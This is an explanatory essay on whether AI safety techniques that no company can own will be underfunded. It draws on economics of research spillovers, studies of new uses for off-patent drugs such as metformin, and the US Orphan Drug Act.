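# Will market and regulatory incentives neglect AI safety techniques that no company can profit from?

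## Why companies underinvest in knowledge that others can copy

Economists have argued since about 1960 that companies spend too little on research whose results other companies can copy. The problem is well known in medicine and may also affect artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing accidents or helping people do harm.

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the diabetes drug metformin in 1995, and other manufacturers began selling cheap copies in 2002. In the following years, cancer doctors gathered tentative evidence that metformin might also treat or prevent cancer, but nobody yet knows whether it does. *Missing Markets for Innovation* (Budish, Durvasula and colleagues, 2025) describes how no company would pay for the clinical trial that could settle the question. If a trial had succeeded, doctors could have prescribed any manufacturer's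 copy, and the company that paid for the trial could not have charged for what it had learned.

Some AI safety methods are in a similar position. Before developers train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, they can remove dangerous material from the training text, such as text that would help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers have shown that this filtering can keep a model from acquiring the dangerous knowledge, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments set up after a 2023 summit. Any developer may copy the method from the published research without paying the people who worked it out. If no company can profit from owning such a method, will anyone pay to develop it, test it properly and put it to use?

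### Public goods and spillovers

A public good is something that many can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who have not paid. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, use four examples to separate public goods from other kinds. A stable climate is a public good because everyone can enjoy it at once, and nobody can withhold it from a country that did nothing to protect it. A barrel of oil is not, because only one refinery can burn it and its owner can refuse to hand it over. A satellite network can serve many customers at once, but its operator can cut off those who do not pay. Fish in the open ocean are hard to fence off, but every catch leaves fewer for other boats. Published knowledge fits the definition of a public good well, since a formula does not wear out with use.

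Research on a public good produces spillovers, which are benefits to people who did not pay for the research. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) gives the example of a firm whose applied research improves a product or a manufacturing process. Other firms then "free-ride" by adopting the improvement.

Suppose a safety project costs 20 and is worth 100 to society. Ten AI developers could use the result and would gain 5 each, while the public would gain the other 50 through fewer accidents. A developer that paid for the project alone would spend 20 to gain 5, so it declines, and society loses a net benefit of 80. The ten developers could split the cost at 2 each and all come out 3 ahead, but any one of them would do better by letting the other nine pay and keeping the full 5. If enough of them reason this way, the project goes unfunded, even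 though the developers' combined gain of 50 would exceed its cost.

### Why knowledge is hard to sell

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic account of this problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which treats invention as the production of information. Information is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing. A buyer who has it can also reproduce it at little or no cost and undercut the seller. An inventor might keep the information and use it privately, but using it productively reveals at least part of it, and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs.

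Arrow expected a free market to underinvest in research because research is risky, inventors capture only part of its value, and information costs the same to produce however many firms use it. He expected the shortfall to be greatest in basic research, whose main use is in further research. If someone discovers that a certain metal resists heat, a second inventor may then test related metals. In principle, the second inventor and everyone who later profits from the second discovery owe the first inventor something, but no patent office could keep track of such debts.

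Arrow showed that even with perfect legal protection, an inventor can collect the whole gain from a modest improvement but only part of the gain from a radical one. In a hypothetical industry that makes and sells a good for 10 a unit, an inventor who cuts the cost to 9 can charge a royalty of 1 per unit and collect the entire gain. If the invention instead cuts the cost to 2, the inventor may earn most by charging 5, which lowers the price to 7 and increases sales. Buyers then get part of the benefit.

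The law gives inventors some protection against copying. A patent lets its holder stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Market exclusivity keeps competing versions of a product off the market for a set period. For new drugs, the FDA enforces it by refusing to approve copies until the period ends. A company can instead keep its invention a trade secret, which protects it for as long as nobody else finds it out.

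These protections do not always work. Budish and colleagues point out that a patent holder must be able to detect copying and have somebody worth suing. They imagine the inventor of a safer motorcycle helmet who can see dozens of small overseas sellers offering copies online but has no practical way to sue any of them. They call it a missing market when patents and secrecy both fail, so that no firm can expect any period of exclusive profit from a socially valuable invention.

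When a patent does protect an invention, it rewards the inventor by restricting who else may use it. Arrow noted that the better this works, the less use society gets from the knowledge. This drawback is especially serious for safety methods. If one AI developer patented a way of preventing dangerous behaviour and charged heavily for it, some competitors would go without it, and the public would bear the risk.

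Richard Nelson made a similar case about basic science in 1959. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, still held that patents on scientific findings slow technology down, because progress depends on many people trying competing ideas and a patent holder can shut them out. But in their early papers he and Arrow had both explained public research mainly as a repair for market failure, and by 2006 he thought this gave a distorted picture, since universities and scientific communities have their own ways of working that market failure can't explain. This matters for AI safety because academics and nonprofit researchers may work on a problem for reasons unrelated to profit, so a technique may still be developed when the commercial incentive is weak.

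### Four reasons a company might pay

An AI safety technique is a method for making an AI system less likely to cause harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Bengio and colleagues discuss these among others:

- Adversarial training: developers attack their own model with trick requests and train it to resist them.
- Content filters: separate software screens what users ask and what the model answers.
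- Chain-of-thought monitoring: a person or another program reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and looks for signs of trouble.

Someone has to develop a technique, someone has to test whether it works on a large model against determined attackers, and each developer then has to bear the cost of using it. These costs may fall on different parties, as when a university group invents a method that a government institute tests and a company adopts. *From the laboratory to the consumer* describes a similar division of work in natural resources, where the public sector finances much of the basic science, while start-ups, established firms and public laboratories scale up the ideas and test them.

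A company can have four reasons to pay for any part of this work: it alone can use the results, the work makes its product more useful, the work protects its reputation and limits its liability, or regulation requires it.

Patents and secrecy are meant to give companies a reason to invest in new knowledge by letting them use it exclusively. A company that builds a better content filter can keep the code secret and sell access to the filter. This approach works less well for a simple idea that a competitor can reproduce from a published paper.

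Making a product more useful can be a strong reason to invest in safety, because some safety problems are also product defects. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers, so agencies will pay more for a model that avoids this mistake. The company that supplies the model therefore has a reason to invest in safety even if no customer blames it directly.

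In Tsoy's mathematical model, though, the supplier collects only part of what its safety work is worth. It trains the AI model once and every customer benefits, but it must bargain with each customer over the fee. When customers pay a flat subscription and also do some safety training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the supplier invests a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the amount that would maximise the industry's combined profits. Here φ is the supplier's bargaining power and ρ is the degree to which its general safety data helps with customers' particular tasks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If both are one half, the supplier invests a quarter of that amount. The customers then make up the difference, each paying separately for work that the supplier could have done once.

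The model also has an opposite effect, in which competing customers tend to spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's profits, because each wants an edge over the others. This is a reason not to assume that competition always erodes safety. But Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The results therefore apply to harms such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, and provide little reassurance about an AI that helps someone make a weapon.

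Reputation and liability, the risk of having to pay damages, can push a company to prevent harm that its customers would not pay to avoid. These incentives are weaker when no one can trace the harm to the company or make it pay. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that it is unclear how well existing liability law suits AI. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, adds that a firm may lack the assets to pay for the damage it causes. A company worth 50 billion dollars that causes a 500-billion-dollar disaster can lose only a tenth of that sum, so it has too little reason to prevent the disaster. Trout also thinks an AI disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did to nuclear power, so a careful company protects its rivals' reputations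 along with its own. Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for a form of compulsory insurance, but the point about limited assets is standard in the economics of law.

Regulation can give companies a reason to invest in safety when the market does not. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires assessments of how certain high-risk systems affect people's fundamental rights. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety never lowers investment and often raises it, although a very strict minimum can drive the supplier out of the market.

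A safety technique is at risk of neglect when all four reasons to invest in it are weak. One example is a published method that lowers the chance of a rare disaster but doesn't improve a model's everyday work. No company can own it, customers would not notice it, most of the disaster's victims would have no dealings with the company, and no law requires it. Using it may also worsen the model's performance, raise its price or delay its release. AI researchers often call these drawbacks the alignment tax.

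### Development, testing and adoption

Neglect can mean that a technique was never developed, that it was never properly tested, or that it passed its tests but isn't used. People often treat these failures as one problem, but they have different remedies.

Spillovers best explain failures of development and testing, because both produce knowledge that others can copy. Trout expects companies to undersupply safety research for this reason and because they must pay much of its cost up front. Metformin is an example of a testing failure, since the drug exists and is cheap but nobody has run the decisive trial. AI safety also has a testing problem. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well companies' risk management practices work in the real world, even though 12 companies published or updated formal safety frameworks in 2025.

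Adopting a known safety technique is a different problem from developing one, because it may produce no new knowledge. The developer bears the cost of using the technique while much of the benefit goes to the public, and it may lose customers to a less careful competitor if it delays a release to run more checks. More research grants would do little to change these incentives.

Blomquist and colleagues describe AI safety as a global public good, meaning that its benefits cross borders, and borrow a distinction from earlier work on such goods. Some need a "single best shot", because once somebody finds a breakthrough, such as a way to verify mathematically how a system will behave, everyone can use it. Others, such as disease control, depend on the "weakest link", because an outbreak in one careless country can spread to the rest. Developing a safety technique looks like a best-shot problem,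 which a single well-funded laboratory might solve, but adoption looks more like a weakest-link problem, since one developer that skips the technique can expose everyone.

They also see drawbacks in calling AI safety a public good. If everybody is responsible for safety, the few companies and governments that control the most advanced systems may find it easier to avoid their own responsibility. Companies may invest less if others expect them to give away results they paid for. And because much safety research also makes AI systems more capable, a state may refuse to share a finding that could help a rival. But companies have a commercial reason to fund safety research that also improves capabilities.

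### Push and pull funding

Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that do not base their decisions on profit and loss, would have to finance part of a society's research. They can use push funding, such as research grants, which pays for work before anyone knows the result, or pull funding, such as prizes, which pays only if someone achieves a stated result.

The American military has tried both leaving companies to fund development and funding it itself. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, the economist C. J. Hitch recalled that before the Second World War the Army Air Corps held competitions for new aircraft, for which companies built prototypes with their own money. Only the winner got a production contract, and the other companies lost what they had spent. By the time Hitch was writing, a new aircraft or missile could cost between half a billion and two billion dollars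 to develop, more than any company could risk. The Air Force now picked a winner from drawings and paid the development costs. Hitch complained that companies promised too much at the drawing stage and faced no competition afterwards.

The choice between push and pull largely determines who bears the risk of failure. If the earlier project, which costs 20 and is worth 5 to the company doing it, has only an even chance of success, the company can expect a benefit of 2.5, so a grant of anything over 17.5 makes the work worthwhile. A prize has to exceed 35, because the company will collect it only half the time. The sponsor pays the same amount on average either way, but if the project fails, the sponsor has wasted the grant, whereas with a prize the company loses the 20 it spent.

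## New uses for off-patent drugs

Around 2002, a cancer doctor was ready to test metformin against cancer but could not find a company to pay for the work. She later told an interviewer that firms pulled out once they realised the results would arrive after the patent expired. Budish and colleagues use her story to introduce a much larger pattern, in which companies almost stop developing new uses for a drug once competitors can sell it.

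Research on metformin continued without a commercial sponsor. Halabi (2018), in *The Drug Repurposing Ecosystem*, credits government and academic money with making it a candidate treatment for breast cancer and polycystic ovary syndrome after Bristol-Myers Squibb, which sold the branded drug, declined to invest in other uses. But much of the cancer research consists of small exploratory trials and studies that compare people who take metformin with people who don't. Many participants have diabetes, and the diabetics who take metformin may differ from those who don't in how ill they are and in their underlying risk of cancer. A 2024 review, which Budish and colleagues cite, linked metformin to a lower risk of many cancers but reported limited confidence in the result, partly because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

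Dementia research has a similar problem. *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer's disease* describes how bumetanide, an old drug with some of the best supporting evidence in the field, went several years without a proper trial and then relied on non-commercial backing. Mirodenafil, which has an owner and a commercial sponsor, reached large international trials. Across the candidates in that review, investment followed ownership at least as closely as it did the quality of the evidence.

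### Why a patent on a new use is hard to enforce

The US patent office would probably have granted a patent on treating cancer with metformin. While only one company sells a drug, it gets paid for every pill, whichever disease the pill treats, so it can recover the cost of testing a new use through higher sales or a higher price. It can no longer recover the cost this way once a generic version goes on sale.

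Suppose a company then proved that metformin treats breast cancer and patented that use. A generic manufacturer could still sell metformin for diabetes by leaving the patented use off its label, a practice known as skinny labelling. Doctors commonly prescribe a drug by its standard scientific name, and the pharmacist usually doesn't know what disease the patient has. Most countries also give pharmacists a financial reason to dispense the cheaper generic, so the breast cancer patient gets the version labelled for diabetes, and the company that paid for the trial earns nothing. *Has the EU Incentive for Drug Repositioning Been Effective?* (Liddicoat, Liddell et al., 2021) describes this sequence in Europe, and it works in much the same way in the United States.

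The company would have little chance of enforcing its patent in court. Under American law, the direct infringers of a method patent are the people who carry out the method, in this case patients and sometimes their doctors. The company cannot tell which of them are using the generic for cancer. Most patients could not pay much in damages, and suing people for treating their own cancer would probably provoke a backlash.

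Generic manufacturers have more money, but they are liable only if they actively encourage the patented use. The Supreme Court interpreted this requirement strictly in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Patent Infringement Liability for “Skinny Label” Generic Drugs* (2026). Amarin had won approval for its drug Vascepa in 2012 as a treatment for very high levels of certain blood fats, and in 2019 for a more common use, reducing the risk of heart disease. Hikma then began selling a generic with only the older use on its label. Amarin sued, pointing out that Hikma had advertised its product as "generic Vascepa" and quoted sales figures that covered both uses. The justices ruled unanimously that this did not amount to active encouragement. The Congressional Research Service says the decision could bring cheap generics to market sooner but may also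 weaken the incentive to look for new uses.

Sometimes a company cannot get a valid patent at all. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court struck down key claims in a patent on pregabalin, an epilepsy drug, as a treatment for nerve pain. The patent contained evidence that the drug relieved inflammatory pain in mice, but the court did not think this made an effect on human nerve pain plausible. A company can wait for better evidence before it files, but if somebody else publishes the idea first, it is no longer new enough to patent.

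### The missing-market model

Budish and colleagues model this problem simply, as a company deciding whether to pay for development. The company first estimates how long it will be the only seller, which depends on whether it relies on secrecy or a patent.

With secrecy, the expected time is

T_secret = p_success × p_secret × Σ (δγη)^t, added up from the launch year onwards with no end date.

Here p_success is the chance that development succeeds, and p_secret is the chance that the company can sell the invention without revealing it. The other terms reduce the value of profits in later years. A company values a profit next year at δ times the same profit today, γ is the chance that nothing better replaces the invention in a given year, and η is the chance that the invention stays secret that year.

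With a patent, the expected time is

T_patent = p_success × p_eligible × p_enforce × Σ (δγ)^t, added up from the launch year to the year the patent expires.

The new terms are p_eligible, the chance that the law allows a patent on this kind of invention, and p_enforce, the chance that the company can stop others from copying it. The company picks whichever route gives the longer time, T*, and invests only if T* multiplied by its yearly profit covers the development cost.

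Secrecy protects some products well. The manufacturer of Zojirushi rice cookers has hidden their cooking logic since the 1980s by building it into a part that breaks when anyone takes the cooker apart. An AI developer can likewise keep a training method secret. But a new use for a drug is worthless until doctors, pharmacists, patients and insurers know about it, so p_secret is zero and the company has to depend on its patent.

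Suppose a company is still the only seller of a drug and could run a $100 million trial of a new use. If the trial succeeds, the company would launch the new use in year 5 and earn $100 million a year in profit from it, with protection through year 14. The trial has a 30 per cent chance of success, and the combined yearly factor δγ is 0.9. The ten protected years are worth about 3.85 years of profit in today's terms. Multiplying by 0.3 gives an expected 1.15 years of profit, or about $115 million, which is more than the trial costs.

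The margin is thin, though. If protection ended after year 11, the company would expect a profit of only about $92 million and would drop the trial. The model therefore predicts that companies will lose interest gradually, starting years before the first generic appears.

Once a generic is on sale, p_enforce is zero, so the expected profit is zero too. A longer patent would add years of profit and a broader one would raise the yearly profit, but neither would help because the total is still multiplied by p_enforce. Enforcement doesn't have to be certain for the trial to be worth running, but at these figures the company would need at least an 87 per cent chance of enforcing its patent.

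Governments could try to raise that chance. If electronic health records showed which disease each prescription was for, a company could charge for the new use alone, and Italy has tried disease-specific prices for some cancer drugs. But this would require close monitoring of what doctors prescribe. Halabi worries that this would damage the relationship between doctors and patients, and that drug companies with access to the records would use them to promote unapproved uses. The alternative is to fund the research another way, such as through grants or prizes.

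The model covers only exclusive use, one of the four reasons to pay. The other three could still justify an investment when T* is zero, but they are weak for old drugs because every manufacturer sells much the same pill and a new use helps them all equally. These reasons may be stronger for an AI developer.

### What happened to 990 drugs

To test the model, Budish and colleagues assembled records on 990 drugs that the FDA first approved between 1985 and 2014. They left out vaccines and other biological drugs, which follow different rules. They counted a drug's exclusivity as ending when the FDA approved the first generic or when all the drug's patents and other exclusive rights expired, whichever came first. Exclusivity lasted about 13 years on average.

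One drug in the sample was Gemzar, which the FDA approved for pancreatic cancer in 1996. Its maker, Lilly, won further approvals for lung cancer in 1998, breast cancer in 2004 and ovarian cancer in 2006. The first generic arrived in November 2010, although Lilly's patent on using such drugs against tumours ran until May 2013.

Across the whole sample, new uses were most common ten years before exclusivity ended, when 7 per cent of drugs gained at least one that year. The rate then fell steadily and was close to zero after exclusivity ended. Of the 511 FDA-approved new uses for these drugs, only 23 came after that point. Some companies might have continued to add uses under a separate application for the same active ingredient, but even counting those approvals, 92 per cent of new uses came before exclusivity ended, compared with 95 per cent in the main analysis.

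Publicly funded researchers published about ten scientific papers a year on the average drug both before and after its exclusivity ended, but papers without public funding became much rarer afterward.

More than half of the 990 drugs in these data had no generic competitor during the period, so for many of them the end of exclusivity is only the date when a competitor could have entered. Sahragardjoonegani, Beall and colleagues (2021), in *Repurposing existing drugs for new uses*, avoided this problem by studying only drugs that did face generics. They followed 197 drugs that the FDA approved from 1997 onwards and found much the same pattern. The yearly chance of a new use peaked at just over 4 per cent, seven to eight years before the first generic, and was close to zero once generics had arrived. Only 3 of the 116 new uses came after that point.

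Both studies also found that most drugs (73 per cent in the larger sample and about two-thirds in the smaller one) never gained a new use, even while their makers had the market to themselves. Exclusivity gives a company a reason to look for new uses, but some drugs may have none worth finding. Some companies may also avoid testing a drug that already sells well, because a new trial can reveal side effects that hurt sales for the original disease.

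### Two rival explanations

The fall in new uses might have nothing to do with patents. Scientists may run out of ideas for a drug as it gets older. Or companies may know all the promising uses early and make sure to finish testing them before generics arrive, in which case no valuable use would be left untested.

Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues dealt with part of this by comparing drugs that had been on sale equally long but faced generics at different ages. This separated a drug's age from the arrival of generics. At any given age, a drug was less likely to gain a new use if generics were close, and least likely if they had already arrived.

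Budish and colleagues looked at whether drugs with longer exclusivity gained more new uses. Companies usually patent a drug before testing it in people, so a drug for a slowly progressing disease, which needs longer trials, reaches the market with fewer years of protection left. The first patent gave the average drug 9.4 years on the market, but a tenth of drugs had 5 years or less and another tenth had 15 or more. Each additional year of exclusivity was associated with about 0.02 more new uses per drug, compared with an average of 0.52. Extra years should have made no difference if ideas had run out or companies had already tested everything worthwhile.

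This comparison is fair only if drugs that need long trials have as many potential uses as drugs that need short ones, which nobody can check directly. The effect is also small, since the average drug would need about 50 more years of exclusivity to gain one more new use. Among drugs that had at least one new use, the data were too sparse to show whether longer exclusivity led to additional ones.

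Another test used fixed-dose combinations, single pills containing two or more drugs, such as the HIV pill Truvada. The FDA treats a combination as a new drug with its own protection, and patients often prefer one pill to several, so a company can still make money from a combination after generic versions of its ingredients go on sale. The chance of an approval for a combination containing a given drug more than doubled in the year the drug lost exclusivity, compared with the year before, and stayed high afterwards. So companies remained interested in the old drugs and kept investing in the kind of work they could still protect.

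The combinations are weaker evidence that undiscovered uses remained. Putting two familiar drugs in one pill is a different scientific problem from finding out whether one of them treats another disease, and companies may launch combinations mainly to keep customers from switching to generics. The effect of longer exclusivity is stronger evidence that new uses remain to be found, as are examples such as aspirin. It took half a century for anyone to recognise that aspirin protects the heart, and nearly 40 more years for doctors to use it widely for this.

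### How many uses are missing, and what they are worth

Budish and colleagues used the effect of longer exclusivity to estimate how many new uses companies would have developed if they could have enforced their rights. Five more years of exclusivity at 0.02 new uses a year gives 0.1 per drug, and twenty more years gives 0.4. The FDA has approved about 2,000 drugs of this kind since 1962, which implies between 200 and 800 missing uses. Those drugs have about 3,000 approved uses, so the missing ones would add roughly 7 to 25 per cent.

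The smaller study gives a figure near the bottom of this range. Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues estimated that without the effect of approaching or actual generic competition, the 197 drugs they studied would have gained 134 new uses instead of 116, or about 0.09 more per drug. But their records stop in 2020, so they could follow many of the drugs for only a few years after generics arrived.

To value a missing use, Budish and colleagues assumed that a typical new drug gives each patient one more year of healthy life, worth $100,000, and that 10,000 patients a year receive it. This comes to $1 billion a year, which they halved because later uses tend to help patients less than the first one. At $0.5 billion each, 200 to 800 missing uses would be worth $100 billion to $400 billion a year. They converted this into a present value of $2.5 trillion to $10 trillion by dividing by 0.04, which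 is a 5 per cent discount rate minus 1 per cent population growth.

The first version of the paper, from September 2025, valued each use higher, at $0.5 billion to $2.5 billion a year, because it allowed for up to 50,000 patients. It calculated the total from the lowest value, so the result was the same.

The total depends heavily on a few assumptions. Changing them one at a time gives these results:

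| Assumption | Value of the missing uses |
|---|---|
| As Budish and colleagues calculated it | $2.5 to $10 trillion |
| 40,000 patients per use, the industry average for specialty drugs | $10 to $40 trillion |
| Discount rate of 7 per cent instead of 5 | $1.7 to $6.7 trillion |
| 5 per cent of the benefit disappears each year as better treatments arrive | $1.1 to $4.4 trillion |

The last row corrects an inconsistency. The model of the company's decision allows for the risk that something better will replace an invention, but the estimate of social value treats every new use as beneficial forever. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the trials, and the upper figures assume that the effect of one additional year of exclusivity holds for twenty. Even so, the loss is at least a trillion dollars in every row, and only much more pessimistic assumptions would make it negligible.

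Such assumptions may not be absurd. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Limits of drug repurposing* (2018) describes a study of more than 800 new molecules over 32 years, in which companies eventually launched only 2 per cent in a different area from the one where they first tested them. By contrast, research that Budish and colleagues cite found that nearly 90 per cent of the best-selling drugs of 1993 had important uses beyond the original one. The two figures measure different things. Best-sellers are unusually successful drugs, and some became best-sellers because they had many uses. The Cambridge study counted only moves into a different area of medicine, but about three-quarters of new uses stay within the same broad area, as Gemzar's did when it went from one cancer to another. The low figure is a good reason to doubt that old drugs will often cure unrelated diseases, but it is less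 relevant to new uses within the same area, which make up most of the estimate.

### Do universities and hospitals fill the gap?

*Repositioning Generic Drugs*, a 2022 study by Liddicoat and different co-authors, challenged the idea that research stops when generics arrive. It counted mid-stage and late-stage clinical trials for 15 drugs that first faced American generics in 2014. Over the next five years, companies kept running trials of about half the drugs at rates the study classed as active, and trials by hospitals and universities increased. According to Liddicoat's summary for GaBI Online, a website about generic medicines, hospitals and universities ran more trials in those five years than the drugs' original makers had run in their busiest five years before generics. Liddicoat concluded that companies may not need more incentives, and that governments could do better by building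 on the academic trials.

This sample is small, and its findings do not necessarily contradict the larger studies, because a drug can enter a trial for a new use without ever being approved for it. Budish and colleagues also found that clinical trials became less common after exclusivity ended but did not stop. Some of those trials were small or early, and others were safety studies or trials that foreign regulators required. Metformin shows that academics can study a drug for decades without settling the main question. Some of the companies in Liddicoat's sample had found ways to protect their new uses, which fits the view that companies invest where they can prevent copying.

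Counting approvals may make the gap look larger than it is. A university doesn't sell the drug, so it has little to gain from adding a new use to the label. If its trial is convincing, doctors can prescribe the drug for the new disease anyway (off-label use). For example, doctors were already giving an old heart medicine to children with a common blood-vessel condition before large randomised trials confirmed that it worked. So some of the 200 to 800 missing uses may already be helping patients, and good evidence may even support a few of them.

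But off-label use is a poor substitute for a large trial. Doctors widely prescribed hormone therapy to prevent heart disease in women after menopause, until better studies showed that it increased the risk of strokes, heart attacks and blood clots. Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues cite research that found little or no scientific basis for 73 per cent of off-label use. Academic trials reduce the damage from the missing market but do not remove it, and the strongest evidence for this is that so many doctors still have to guess whether an off-label use works.

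### Would more exclusivity help?

The European Union already rewards companies for finding new uses. A new drug gets ten years of protection from generics, and its maker can earn an eleventh by winning approval for a sufficiently valuable new use within the first eight years. Liddicoat and colleagues compared drugs from before and after this rule took effect in 2005. Before the rule, 42.2 per cent of companies found a new use within eight years, and that share did not rise afterwards.

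This is at most weak evidence against Budish and colleagues, because they would predict only a very small effect. If one more year of exclusivity produces 0.02 more new uses per drug, a before-and-after comparison could easily miss the increase. The European rule also does nothing for a drug that already has generic competitors, because the company must find the new use while the drug is still protected.

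Halabi thinks stronger exclusivity could do as much harm as good. A company that could extend its monopoly by finding one new use might choose the easiest one and ignore better candidates. It might also be less willing to share compounds and data with university researchers, who did much of the work on metformin. Some companies would use the extra protection mainly to keep prices high on products they had barely changed. Patients would then pay more for the drug's original use to fund research into another. Budish and colleagues estimate that each additional year of exclusivity would produce very little of that research. They do not recommend longer exclusivity either, and used the extra five to twenty years only to estimate the size of the loss.

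### Research that takes too long to pay

Even an enforceable patent may give a company no reason to invest if the research takes too long. In 2015 Budish, Roin and Williams, who also co-wrote the missing-market study, published *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, about cancer trials. Patients with advanced cancer often die within months or a few years, so a trial can soon show whether a treatment helps them live longer. Trials of treatments for early-stage cancer take longer because those patients live longer. The patent runs during the trial, so a longer trial leaves the company fewer years to profit from a success. The paper found that companies invest less in treatments that take longer to test, and estimated that each additional year before a treatment reaches the market reduces research investment by 7 to 23 per cent.

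In the earlier example, delay would quickly remove the company's incentive. If the company could not launch its new use until year 10 instead of year 5, and the patent still ended after year 14, its expected profit would fall from $115 million to about $43 million. If it could not launch until year 15, its expected profit would be zero, even though nobody had copied anything.

The 2015 study could not establish how much of this was due to patents. Managers and investors may also turn down slow projects out of impatience, regardless of patent rules. The newer finding that drugs with more exclusivity gain more new uses suggests that patents explain at least part of it.

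Governments have more ways to deal with delay than with unenforceable patents. They can start the patent term when the drug goes on sale, extend that term, or approve drugs based on early signs of success, such as a shrinking tumour, without waiting to see how long patients live. These measures would encourage trials of new drugs for early-stage cancer, but they would not lead a company to test whether metformin prevents cancer in healthy people. That trial might take many years, and every manufacturer would still be free to sell the pill.

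## The Orphan Drug Act

A drug company may lose money on a treatment for a rare disease even if it holds a sound patent, because a clinical trial costs about as much for a disease with ten thousand patients as for one with ten million. Before 1983, companies often left such drugs undeveloped, along with others that nobody could patent. People called them orphan drugs, and in 1983 the US Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act to encourage companies to develop them.

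### What the law offers

Under the original Act, a company had to show that it could not expect to recover the cost of a drug from American sales. This was hard to prove, and few companies responded. In 1984 Congress added a simpler test, under which a drug qualifies if it treats a disease affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) reports that government inspectors later called this limit arbitrary because it came from estimates of how many people had narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis. *Policy strategies for inclusion of pregnant and lactating women in vaccine research* notes that a drug for a more common disease can still qualify under the original test.

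Most of the incentives reduce the company's costs. The largest is a tax credit, which Congress set at 50 per cent of the cost of clinical trials and cut to 25 per cent in 2017. At the old rate, the company could also deduct the other half of the cost from its taxable income, and *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases* estimates the combined saving at about 70 per cent. The FDA also waives its application fee, which can exceed $3 million according to *Special FDA designations for drug development*, and awards about a dozen research grants a year. The credit and the grants are push funding.

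Market exclusivity is the part of the law that can raise a company's revenue. For seven years after approving an orphan drug, the FDA will not approve another company's version of it for the same disease. Congress first offered this only for unpatented drugs, then extended it to all orphan drugs in 1985. The seven years run alongside any patent, so they add nothing if the patent lasts longer. *Incentives for orphan drug research and development in the United States* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and colleagues, 2008) found that new orphan drugs had an average of 11.7 years of protection, of which the Act contributed 0.8.

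### How many more trials

People often judge the Act by counting approvals. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues cite an estimate that 58 of the drugs the FDA approved between 1967 and 1983 could have qualified as orphan drugs. From 1983 to 2007, the FDA granted 322 orphan approvals. *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions* (Fermaglich and Miller, 2023) counted 882 by the end of 2022, using a slightly different method.

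These totals overstate the increase. The 322 approvals covered 239 products, because the FDA can approve one product for several diseases. Only 115 new active substances first reached the market as orphan drugs, or 4.6 a year, compared with about 3.4 qualifying drugs a year before the Act. The 115 probably leave out most biological drugs, which the FDA approves by a different route. Adding all 52 biological products in the data would still give fewer than seven a year, about double the earlier rate.

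The Act was also not the only cause. Over the same period, drug companies spent more on research, the biotechnology industry grew, and the FDA sped up its reviews. HIV, unknown to doctors before the 1980s, has more orphan approvals than any other disease. Companies had already promised to send the FDA applications for 15 orphan drugs before the Act passed.

Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, tried to separate the law's effect from these trends. An earlier version, *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (2006), describes the method in detail. Yin started with 1,177 uncommon diseases that a patients' organisation had listed soon after the Act passed. Of these, 1,023 affected fewer than 200,000 Americans throughout the study, while 148 always affected more and served as a comparison group. Yin counted the new clinical trials for each disease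 from 1981 to 1994.

Companies started about 11 trials a year for the rare diseases in the three years before the 1984 change, and about 72 a year afterwards. But trials for the comparison group, which did not qualify, also rose, from about 19 a year to 70. After allowing for this general growth, Yin estimated that the Act increased new trials for rare diseases by 68 per cent. As a check, Yin looked at six diseases, including multiple sclerosis, that lost their orphan status when estimates of their patient numbers passed 200,000. New trials for them fell by about 30 per cent.

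The effect seemed to depend on how rare the disease was. For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, the number of new trials roughly doubled in the first three years, but most of this increase later disappeared. For diseases with 100,000 to 200,000 patients, the increase was larger and most of it lasted. However, only nine diseases were in this second group, and Yin could not statistically rule out that both groups responded in the same way.

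### Why a tax credit does little for the rarest diseases

There is also a theoretical reason to expect this difference. A company will develop a drug if

R > (1 − s) × C

where R is the profit it expects from sales, C is the cost of development, and s is the share of that cost that the credit covers. Suppose the trials cost $100 million. A 50 per cent credit brings the company's cost down to $50 million, so a drug that would earn $70 million becomes worth developing. A drug for a much rarer disease that would earn $20 million still loses $30 million. At today's 25 per cent rate, the company would pay $75 million and would turn down both.

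Yin thinks the early burst of trials for the rarest diseases came largely from drugs that companies had already discovered and shelved. Much of the work on these drugs was done, so even small sales could justify the remaining cost once the government paid half of it. After companies used up this stock, new projects had to start from the beginning, and few of them could be profitable.

Forty years after the Act, most rare diseases still have no treatment. Fermaglich and Miller found approved orphan drugs for 392 diseases, or about 5 per cent of the 7,000 to 10,000 known rare diseases. Cancer drugs accounted for 38 per cent of the approvals. Fermaglich and Miller attribute this concentration to scientific progress and heavy public spending on cancer research, so small markets are probably not the only reason other diseases have fewer drugs.

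### Subdivided diseases and blockbusters

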